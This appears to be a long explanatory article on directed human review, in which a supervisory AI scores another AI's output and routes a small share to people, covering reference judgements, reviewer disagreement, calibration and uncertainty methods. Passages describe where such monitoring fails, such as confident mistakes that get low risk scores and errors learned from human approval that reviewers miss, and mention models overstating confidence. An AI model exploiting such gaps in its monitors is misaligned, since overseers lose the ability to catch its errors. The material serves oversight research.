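# How supervisory AI agents can direct human review when correct answers are unavailable

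## The problem: more AI output than people can check, and no answer key

Directed human review is a way of overseeing an AI system that produces more than people can read. A second AI system goes through the output first, estimates which parts are likely to be wrong and sends a small share to a person, who accepts, corrects or rejects each item. Hospitals sort patients and auditors pick accounts to examine in much the same way. The AI case is harder in that often nobody has the correct answers, so a team cannot easily tell how well the second system chose, or how many errors both it and the person missed.

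This problem belongs to scalable oversight, a research field whose definition has shifted. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively when training AI. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) sets out both definitions and argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does.

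*AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, and their values differ and conflict. Their limited attention restricts how much work they can get through. They are also limited in counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise), and they can verify only what their expertise covers. Directed review mainly addresses limited attention. It can also help with limited expertise if the second system finds the right specialist or lays out the evidence well, but it does not make the reviewer an expert.

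The shortage of human attention is clearest in software development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging as of May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fairly good measure of reviewers' workload, since somebody has to read them. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep pace.

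Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of strain in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. About 80% of changes with no detected AI use received a formal human review, the same as before. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traceable AI use. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so the figures only suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. They do show that the review rate can hold steady while the amount of reviewing changes a lot.

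### Three roles and the path of one output

Directed review involves three parties. The overseen system is the AI whose outputs or actions need checking. The supervisory agent is a second AI that scores those outputs, decides which go to a person and prepares what the person sees. The reviewer is the person who gives a verdict.

Suppose the overseen system summarizes an engineer's report on a database failure. The supervisory agent compares the summary with the report and assigns a risk score, a number for how likely the summary is to be wrong. It then triages the summary by ranking it against the rest of the week's output. If the score is low, the summary goes out without human review. If it is high, the agent escalates the summary to a reviewer, perhaps with the sentence that looks doubtful and the passage of the report that seems to contradict it. The reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects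 the summary, and the team records the verdict.

A wrong summary can get through this process in two ways. The agent may give it a low score, so nobody opens it, or a reviewer may open it and accept it, sometimes through automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated system without enough checking. The supervisory agent's resources are also limited. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes AI agents that can run many searches but follow up only a few results in depth, and an agent that scores thousands of summaries must also choose which ones to examine closely.

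*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel in medicine, where an AI tool looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, oversight software flags possible misdiagnoses, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Gaube, Langer and colleagues regard oversight as the human's activity, which the software only supports. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of completed reviews would not measure.

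Partial versions of the supervisory agent already exist. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase before it merges. The company estimated in retrospect that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, given that skilled engineers wrote the code, but the review would have missed the other two thirds. In mathematics, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) introduces a filter that removes invalid solutions before experts see the rest. One step proposes an error and a separate step tests whether it is real, to avoid discarding valid solutions that the experts were meant to find.

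In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which operates before or while a system runs and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which works through policy and governance or after the event and often aims to detect and repair failures. Under this scheme, an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly is oversight, and it can prevent a failure only if the person can intervene. If incident summaries go out immediately and reviewers read them later, the review is only oversight. If the software instead holds every escalated summary until a reviewer rules on it, the hold is a control.

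Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use "AI control" more narrowly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, to mean safeguards that limit the harm a model can do even if it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They treat these safeguards as a second line of defence behind amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge a model's behaviour well enough to train it.

### Why the answer key is missing

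Ground truth, the correct verdict on an output, can be missing because it costs too much to obtain, arrives late, or lies beyond the reviewer's expertise, or because informed people disagree about what is right. The reason it is missing limits what a team can use as a substitute.

The usual obstacle to checking code is the amount of work involved. Somebody could reconstruct what a change should do, read every branch, run the tests and compare the result with the task, but that takes far more work than clicking "approve", as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The same work cites a report that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week. If a full check of each change took an hour (an assumed figure), checking them all would occupy more than thirty people full time. It is also unclear when a checker can stop. Wilkins (2026),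 in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh, who observes that people verifying AI work cannot tell beforehand whether it contains a mistake, where a mistake would be or what it would look like. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that if the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of human checking, some checks become uneconomic even though they are still possible, which creates pressure to deploy unverified work. A team in this position can at least pay to establish the correct answer in a few cases.

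When a radiologist passes a mammogram as clear, nobody can tell that day whether the reading is right. Some mistakes surface later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A Swedish trial called MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and to highlight suspicious areas. Its interval-cancer results came out only in January 2026. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 of the 420 cancers in the AI group, and doctors found the other 82 afterwards.

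There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 in the comparison group, which ecancer presents as a 12% reduction. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, the trial's paper, reports in its abstract a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio. Even after a two-year wait for outcomes, then, the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but leaves open whether it was better. The evidence is firmer for a gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

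Even with unlimited time, a reviewer sometimes cannot tell whether an answer is correct. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems for AI systems. OpenAI (2026) published its model's attempts and at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. It changed its view after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* records the final verdict as incorrect. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own tests, the AIs gave confident proofs of all ten problems, but only two were correct. The same difficulty arises outside research mathematics. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* gives the example of human judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

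Computer-checked proofs reduce the need for expertise without removing it. A proof checker establishes whether a conclusion follows, but an expert must still judge whether the formal statement matches the meaning of the original question. In one collection that *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examines, the checked proofs total 20.6 megabytes and the statements that need human audit total 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. When no single expert can supply the answer, several may each be able to rule out some answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial verdicts to estimate a system's performance without a full set of correct answers.

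People may also disagree about an output, and more time or expertise may not settle the disagreement. Anthropic's staff judge code by whether it works and whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Tests can largely settle whether it works. But Anthropic reports that its staff, who know the codebase and work with the code every day, do not fully agree on how easy Claude's code is to understand and extend. Many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Disagreement can be even wider on questions that involve values. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, notes that values differ between people and cultures and change over time.

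*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On these tasks, reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. A team should therefore treat even its best human verdict as a reference judgement, a stand-in for ground truth that may itself be mistaken.

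A single kind of work, such as summarizing incidents, can have all four problems. Checking a summary against the full logs may take hours, and a misdiagnosis may be discovered only when the fault recurs a month later. The reviewer may not know the subsystem, and two good engineers may disagree about whether leaving out a contributing cause is a serious error.

### An illustrative workload, and the measures it needs

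In this invented example, an AI writes 10,000 summaries of technical incident reports a week. Of these, 200 are seriously wrong, though the team does not know it. Reviewers have time to check 500.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the share of output that a team can check when capacity falls short: m + (1 − m) × V / (κG). Here m is the share of checking that machines can do alone, V is human capacity, G is the number of outputs and κ is the human effort each one needs. With no automatic checking and one unit of effort per summary, the share is 500 / 10,000, or 5%. The formula doesn't account for how people allocate their attention or for the error rate of the outputs they leave unchecked. In this example, the result depends almost entirely on how the team uses the 5% it can check.

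Suppose 120 of the 500 summaries with the highest risk scores are wrong, and reviewers recognise 70% of the wrong summaries they check. The table compares that week with one in which the team picks 500 summaries at random, assuming reviewers recognise the same share of wrong summaries in both.

| Illustrative week | 500 highest risk scores | 500 chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries among the 500 | 120 | about 10 |
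| Precision | 24% | about 2% |
| Triage recall | 60% | about 5% |
| Wrong summaries that reviewers catch | 84 | about 7 |
| Wrong summaries left uncorrected | 116 | about 193 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of the selected outputs that are wrong, and triage recall is the share of all wrong outputs that triage sends to a person. The catch rate is the share of the wrong outputs shown to a reviewer that they recognise as wrong, here 70%. The precision of a random batch is roughly the base rate but varies by chance, so most weeks the batch would hold between 4 and 16 wrong summaries.

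Multiplying triage recall by the catch rate gives the share of all errors caught, which is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, or 84 of the 200. Of the 116 missed, nobody opened 80, and reviewers opened and accepted the other 36. Perfect reviewers would raise the total caught from 84 to 120, and perfect triage would raise it to 140. The Swedish trial's 80.5% corresponds to this combined share, not to triage recall, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

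Risk scores are well calibrated if they match how often the summaries are wrong. Of 100 summaries scored 0.3, for example, about 30 should be wrong. Well-calibrated scores would add up to about 200 over the whole week's output, matching the week's 200 wrong summaries, and to about 120 over the top 500. If every score were halved, the order would stay the same, so reviewers would get the same 500 summaries and triage recall would still be 60%. But the scores would then add up to about 100, and anyone who read them as probabilities would expect half as many wrong summaries as there are.

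The team sees very little of this. At the end of the week it has 84 corrections, assuming that reviewers never reject a sound summary. If it treats those 84 as all the errors, it will put the error rate at 0.84%, less than half the true figure. If it scales up from the reviewed batch, 84 in 500, it will estimate 1,680 wrong summaries, more than eight times the true number, because the agent picked those 500 for looking suspicious. Reviewers find only 7 errors in the random batch of 500, but that gives a better estimate, 140 in 10,000. The estimate is still below the true 200 because reviewers passed three wrong summaries in that batch.

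## Deciding what will count as an error

In the invented workload, 200 of the week's 10,000 summaries were seriously wrong, but that number depends on what the team means by "wrong". It might be 900 if any incorrect timestamp counts, or 60 if the team counts only mistakes that would send an engineer to repair the wrong component. The base rate, triage recall and catch rate all change with the definition, so the team needs to settle it before the supervisory agent scores anything. The team also needs to settle whose verdict, or which later event, decides whether a particular summary is wrong.

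### Different statements need different standards

A person who reads AI output first has to work out what kind of statement they are looking at, as Naito points out in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), whereas a person who reads a thermometer already knows that the number is a temperature and can compare it with an external standard. Naito would judge facts by truth, calculations by correctness, inferences by plausibility, opinions by justification and narratives by coherence. The table applies the first four standards to an invented incident summary.

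| Statement in the summary | Kind | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The database rejected new entries from 02:14 to 03:01 | Fact | Compare the times with the logs |
| The outage lasted 57 minutes | Calculation | Subtract one time from the other, which gives 47 |
| A software update probably used up the server's memory | Inference | See whether the evidence fits this cause better than others |
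| The engineer on call responded too slowly | Opinion | Look for reasons, and for an agreed response time |

Splitting the summary lets the team use a different checker for each part. A program can redo the subtraction, while the memory explanation may need a specialist. Splitting also changes the error rate. If each summary contains eight statements, the week's 10,000 summaries contain 80,000. If each of the 200 wrong summaries has one wrong statement, the error rate is 2% of summaries but only 0.25% of statements. The team has to say which rate it means, and which wrong statements are serious enough to make the whole summary wrong.

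A reviewer who checks statements one at a time will miss some errors. All four statements in a summary could be right even though it leaves out a second outage an hour later. Several statements could also rest on the same misread graph but look like independent evidence for a conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues describe this problem in research, where findings that are each correct within their stated uncertainty can lead to an overconfident conclusion because they share assumptions. The reviewer therefore also needs to give a verdict on the whole summary.

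### Four ways to settle a verdict

The easiest standard to reuse is a rubric, a written set of criteria with examples. It takes some expert time at the start and whenever the team revises it. Its main weakness is that people interpret the same words differently. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Their rubric was long and fairly specific, with a scale from 1 for a typical AI idea to 5 for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Even so, the researchers' preferences between pairs of proposals matched only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

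AI models may not follow a rubric even when its instructions are clear. Under the rubric, researchers were supposed to judge a proposal's content and pay little attention to how well it answered the question that had prompted it. AI models received the same rubric, but when they compared two answers to the same question, they still based 42% of their written justifications on that question. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. A supervisory agent could misapply a team's rubric in the same way. Reviewers can also agree on a wrong judgment because of a gap in the rubric. If it never mentions omissions, they may all pass the summary that left out the second outage.

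Taking the majority verdict of several independent reviewers costs more than using one reviewer, but it can cancel out individual mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each give the right verdict 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right in 0.75³, or 42.2%, of cases. Exactly two are right in 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or another 42.2%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time.

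With three reviews per summary, the team's 500 reviews cover only 166 summaries. The team can cover more by calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree, since two who agree already form a majority. The first two reviewers disagree 37.5% of the time, so each summary takes 2.375 reviews on average and the team can cover about 210.

The gain shrinks when reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose four fifths of the summaries are straightforward, and each reviewer judges 90% of them correctly. The other fifth contain a plausible but false explanation, which each reviewer recognizes as false only 15% of the time. Each reviewer is still right 75% of the time, but the majority is right on 97% of the straightforward summaries and only 6% of the misleading ones.

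| Reviewers per summary | Majority right, if mistakes are unrelated | Majority right, if a fifth of summaries mislead most reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 9 | 95% | 80% |

In the last column, adding reviewers soon stops helping, because a larger panel is almost certain to judge the straightforward summaries correctly and the misleading ones incorrectly. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI judges.

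Even 84% accuracy is a fairly weak standard when most outputs are sound. The 500 summaries with the highest risk scores included 120 wrong ones and 380 sound ones. If three independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time on both kinds, their majority verdict would reject 101 of the wrong summaries and 59 of the sound ones, so more than a third of the "errors" on the team's list would be false alarms.

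Expert adjudication, in which a specialist settles disagreements, makes better use of scarce expertise. But the specialist never sees cases where both reviewers made the same mistake. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, this happens in about 6% of cases, so even an infallible specialist could raise accuracy only to 94%. In the example with misleading summaries, both reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, which limits accuracy to 85%. Sending the specialist some cases where the reviewers agreed would at least reveal the problem.

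Reviewers can also try to settle a disagreement by discussing it. In *TASTE*, pairs of researchers scored proposals separately, discussed their differences and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared the results with the views of researchers outside the discussion, to guard against counting one partner's persuasion of the other as an improvement. Among verdicts held with strong confidence, agreement with these outside researchers rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%, so discussion seems to have helped. Across all confidence levels, though, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after it. The useful verdicts were those that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and there were only a few dozen of them.

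Finally, the team can wait for an outcome. This takes little reviewing time, but the outcome may come too late to correct the summary, and a wrong diagnosis stays hidden if the fault never recurs. The outcome may also be a poor measure of what the team cares about. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) judged research papers by how quickly they collected citations, though its authors suspect this measure is flawed. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the research literature up to 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely the proposals matched what researchers published in 2026. A good idea that nobody pursued would score poorly on that measure.

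### What disagreement between reviewers can mean

When two reviewers disagree, the team needs to know why before it chooses between their judgments. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had an AI model, Fable 5, classify the main cause of 129 disagreements. The results depend on how accurately the model interpreted the transcripts, but they suggest that a vote is often the wrong response.

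In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. A team can look for such carelessness by giving reviewers the same summary again some days later. If a reviewer reverses their verdict without new information, one of the two verdicts was probably a slip. Asking both reviewers to point to the passage they based their verdict on is quicker and will often resolve the disagreement.

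Another 11% came from unclear wording, where researchers found the proposal itself confusing or disagreed about how far it had to answer the question. When a rubric is unclear, disagreements tend to concentrate on one criterion, which each reviewer interprets differently but applies consistently. If half the reviewers treat a missing contributing cause as a serious error and half don't, telling them to be more careful won't help. The team should rewrite the rule, add the disputed summary as an example and revisit earlier verdicts that depended on the old wording. Otherwise, the error rate will appear to change when only the definition has changed.

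A further 21% came from differences over what makes research good. One researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while a colleague thought it lacked novelty. After discussion, they understood each other's reasons but still disagreed. A majority vote in such a case only shows which preference was more common among whoever reviewed it. Whoever is responsible for the work should decide which value takes priority, or the team should record the split and not count the output as an error.

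The largest group, 32%, fits none of these descriptions. Some researchers did not know about relevant earlier work, and others had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. The remedy is better information, which can come from the missing document, a specialist or, where possible, a test. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers cases from their own narrow areas of expertise.

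Some disagreements don't fit neatly into either wording or values. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) discusses plasma cells, which doctors count in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The World Health Organization's criteria require that plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, so the classification of borderline cells can change a diagnosis. When two haematologists disagree about such a cell, Gitau argues, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. An AI trained on one haematologist's labels learns that person's version, while a majority vote hides that the cell was borderline. Gitau prefers soft labels, which preserve the spread of opinion. For example, if two of three reviewers rejected a summary, its error label would be 0.67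 instead of "wrong".

Another option is to set disputed cases aside. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes having at least three experts judge each case and marking the case as ambiguous if agreement falls below 60%. A team using this rule must say how it calculates agreement. If agreement means the share of reviewers in the majority, three reviewers giving yes-or-no verdicts will always reach at least 67%, so no case will count as ambiguous. If it means the share of pairs who agree, a two-to-one split scores 33% and the case counts as ambiguous. Removing disputed cases also leaves an easier set, so the team should report how many it removed.

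### How weak reference judgements are on a hard task

The *TASTE* test shows how little careful filtering leaves. Baig and colleagues started with 135 proposals and assigned four researchers to each. They kept pairs for which one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and one researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of them.

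Other researchers' scores agreed with those answers an estimated 77% of the time, though other ways of choosing which pairs to keep gave figures between 70% and 82%. The *TASTE* post on LessWrong reports a stricter comparison, using only pairs that the same outside researcher had scored, which gave 83% but covered just 50 pairs. All these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. If each pair had a right answer and both sides made unrelated mistakes equally often, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. If they shared mistakes, they could agree just as often and be right less often.

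Fable 5, the best AI model in August 2026, matched the researchers' answers 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is only just distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues found that every other leading model they tested was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. Extra reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its low-effort setting, but did not consistently help the four other models tested this way.

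The comparison with people is less clear because the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and the models had not. In the comments on the LessWrong post, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Another commenter calculated that reading and discussion took only about ten minutes per proposal. The test therefore gives little idea of what people or models could do with a full day for each proposal.

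Models also look much better when judged by experimental results, as in *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which set participants eight AI research problems. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result and that of *TASTE* can both be right, because *TasteVal* measures how well someone designs experiments on a given problem, while *TASTE* concerns which proposals are worth pursuing. A model's success on work that experiments can settle does not show that it can replace expert judgement elsewhere.

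### Why approval does not establish correctness

Bowkis and colleagues contrast crisp tasks with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success. Reviewers can all agree on a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task and still be wrong. Other fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, since people can recognise a bus in a picture without being able to define one.

Their historical example of flawed judgement is the luminiferous aether, a substance through which light supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In 1880, a majority vote among physicists or an expert adjudicator would probably have endorsed the aether. A further problem is that when AI systems learn from human approval, their remaining errors will tend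 to be ones that people miss.

Tasks that look well defined can also require judgment. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the result. An agent that summarizes an incident must decide which events to include.

Physicists were able to correct their mistaken belief in the aether because they could keep running experiments. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, cannot rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken safety assessment might lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This argument is weaker for incident summaries. A wrong diagnosis may lead to another expensive outage, but the team then learns from the outage that the diagnosis was wrong.

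One reply is to delegate only work whose success can be measured. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests giving AIs safety problems with easily verified numerical scores, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. Anthropic tried something similar by having AI agents look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. It reports that their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers.

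This still requires human judgement, because people have to choose the scores. frmsaul acknowledges this and adds that some questions are hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also describes evaluations of this kind as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Still, a team can examine one choice of measure far more thoroughly than thousands of separate outputs.

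Bowkis and colleagues consider two other replies. Developers could train AIs on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to hard ones, but they cannot directly check whether it has. They could also break a hard task into parts that people can judge, but existing methods lack a good way to recombine the parts when the evidence overlaps, as with the incident summary whose statements all rested on one graph. A team that has to rely on approval for some verdicts can at least track two error rates, one for mistakes that a log, a test or a later event has confirmed and one for those that rest on reviewers' opinions.

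## Estimating which outputs are likely to be wrong

Once error has been defined, the supervisory agent has to score all 10,000 summaries for risk without knowing which are wrong. Most methods look for signs that a model is unsure of what it wrote. They work only to the extent that models are unsure when they are wrong, so a confident mistake usually gets a low risk score.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and notes that researchers built nearly all of the established ones for a single question with a single answer. An incident summary is close to that case, but when an AI agent takes fifty actions to repair the database, its confidence behaves differently.

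### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The simplest confidence score is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities. For a four-token phrase with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the score is about 0.36. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) gives formulas for this score and several variants.

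The product shrinks as the text gets longer. A summary of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, would score only 0.13. The geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L) for L tokens, corrects for length and gives 0.99 for the summary and 0.78 for the phrase. But small errors barely change it. If one of the 200 tokens is a doubtful digit with a probability of 0.3, the mean falls only from 0.990 to 0.984. Using the lowest probability instead would flag the digit, but it would also flag unusual, harmless words. It may be better to score only the tokens that matter, such as times and component names. Similarly, Bouchard and Chauhan score the tokens of each action an AI agent takes and ignore the reasoning before it.

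Using token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates them anyway, but some providers don't reveal them. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also measure how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be correct. A model may split probability between "47 minutes" and "about three quarters of an hour" because it is uncertain about the wording, even if it is certain how long the outage lasted.

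### Stated confidence and guessing

The agent can also ask a model how likely its answer is to be right. In Bouchard and Chauhan's version, the model outputs "yes" or "no" for whether its answer is correct, along with the probability that this verdict is right. A "no" with a probability of 0.8 therefore becomes a confidence of 0.2 in the answer. This method takes one extra request and works with any model.

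Models often overstate their confidence, especially on hard tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared agents' stated confidence with their results. The average gap was 0.12 on SimpleQA's factual questions, 0.45 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3.1, are now old, so the steep rise in the gap matters more than the exact figures.

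Stated confidence is also coarse, because models tend to repeat a few numbers. If reviewers can check 500 summaries, and 200 have a confidence below 0.8 while another 3,000 have exactly 0.8, the agent can send the first 200 for review but has to choose the other 300 at random. When Fan and colleagues tested models on programming problems, the models' stated confidence scores allowed between 10 and 17 cut-off points.

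Declining to answer is a cruder sign of doubt. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures it with a factual recall test called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the test reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. In autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79% at maximum effort, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

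It is easy to mistake this rate for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Here are two invented models, each facing 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Declined | 8 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 13% | 13% |

Answers from the two models are equally likely to be wrong, but model A guesses at most of the questions it can't answer, while model B declines most of them, so the supervisory agent can see where help is needed. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%.

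### Agreement across repeated samples

Another approach is to run the overseen system on the same report several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but it does require a way to tell when two answers mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings but the same answer.

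Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The agent then computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Lin and colleagues trace the method to papers by Kuhn, Farquhar and others in 2023 and 2024.

For example, the agent might ask ten times what caused an outage. Seven answers blame a memory leak, two blame a full disk and one blames a network fault. The entropy is

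−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that comes with natural logarithms. The lowest possible value is 0, when all ten answers agree, and the highest is ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ.

The 0.80 measures how spread out the sampled answers are, so it is the same whichever answer the summary gives. Seven of the ten samples support a summary that names the memory leak as the cause, but only one supports a summary that names the network fault. The agent should therefore also record how many samples agree with the summary it is scoring.

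Now suppose the engineer's report contains a mislabelled graph that leads all ten answers to blame the memory leak. The answers form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten identical correct answers would also score 0. Drawing a hundred samples would not help, because more samples improve the estimate of what the system tends to answer but give no information about whether that answer is true.

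Agreement can even be misleading. If the system makes the same mistake in 95% of its attempts, all ten samples will contain it about 60% of the time. In most of the other cases, nine answers will be wrong and one correct, and a score based on agreement would mark the correct answer as the risky one. Repeated sampling can catch mistakes that vary between attempts, but to catch a consistent mistake, the agent needs other evidence, such as the logs or a different model that does not make the same mistake.

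The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten samples for each of the 10,000 summaries means 100,000 extra answers a week, and comparing every pair within each set of ten takes up to 450,000 comparisons. A team could reduce this by scoring every summary with a simpler method first, then sampling only for those that are still in doubt.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model's answer is wrong. A team trains the probe on activations from answers that people have already marked right or wrong. After that, scoring an answer takes very little computing.

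Activations can hold information that the model's answers don't reveal. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small probes distinguished questions that a larger model could answer from questions that nobody could. Probes therefore have at least some chance of catching mistakes that a model would state confidently.

Probes require more from the team than the other methods do. The team must be able to read the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. It also needs labeled examples, and the probe will learn any mistakes in the labels. If reviewers approved every summary that left out a second outage, the probe will learn to treat such summaries as sound. Lin and colleagues also found that researchers have rarely used probes to judge whether an agent's actions are correct.

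### Missing information and ambiguous requests

Even a good risk score isn't enough for the agent to decide how to handle uncertainty. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information would remove, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain regardless of the model's knowledge. An ambiguous request causes aleatoric uncertainty.

In theory, entropy divides cleanly into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If one version of a model assigns 100% probability to memory as the cause of an outage, and an equally plausible version assigns 100% to the disk, their average prediction is 50% for each cause, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. All of this entropy is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the versions. If each version instead assigns 50% to each cause, the total entropy is the same, but all of it counts as aleatoric because the versions agree.

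However, as Lin and colleagues explain, a team usually has only one deployed model. If there is no second version to compare it with, the formula counts all of the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model merely lacks a fact. In practice, the agent can instead clarify the request and check whether the answers converge. Suppose half the samples give the length of an outage as 47 minutes and half give 95. "The outage" might mean the time when the database rejected entries or the time when customers couldn't use the website. If the agent specifies the database and every sample then gives 47, the request was ambiguous. The agent should ask whoever wanted the summary which figure they meant, since both are right and searching the logs wouldn't help.

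If the samples still disagree after the clarification, the model is missing information. The agent should fetch the log or pass the summary to someone who knows the system. Asking the person who requested the summary would probably waste their time, because they may not know either. If the doubt comes from a monitoring tool, the agent can repeat the query or check the result against another tool.

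If the agent has to ask a question, it can choose the one it expects to reduce entropy most. With four equally likely readings of a request, the entropy is 1.39 nats. A question that splits the readings into two pairs removes 0.69 nats on average, while a question about a single reading removes 0.56. The agent should ask only if the answer is worth the interruption.

### Measuring the quality of a risk score

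Researchers use three main measures, all of which need outputs that somebody has marked as wrong or sound.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs with similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share that are wrong in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group.
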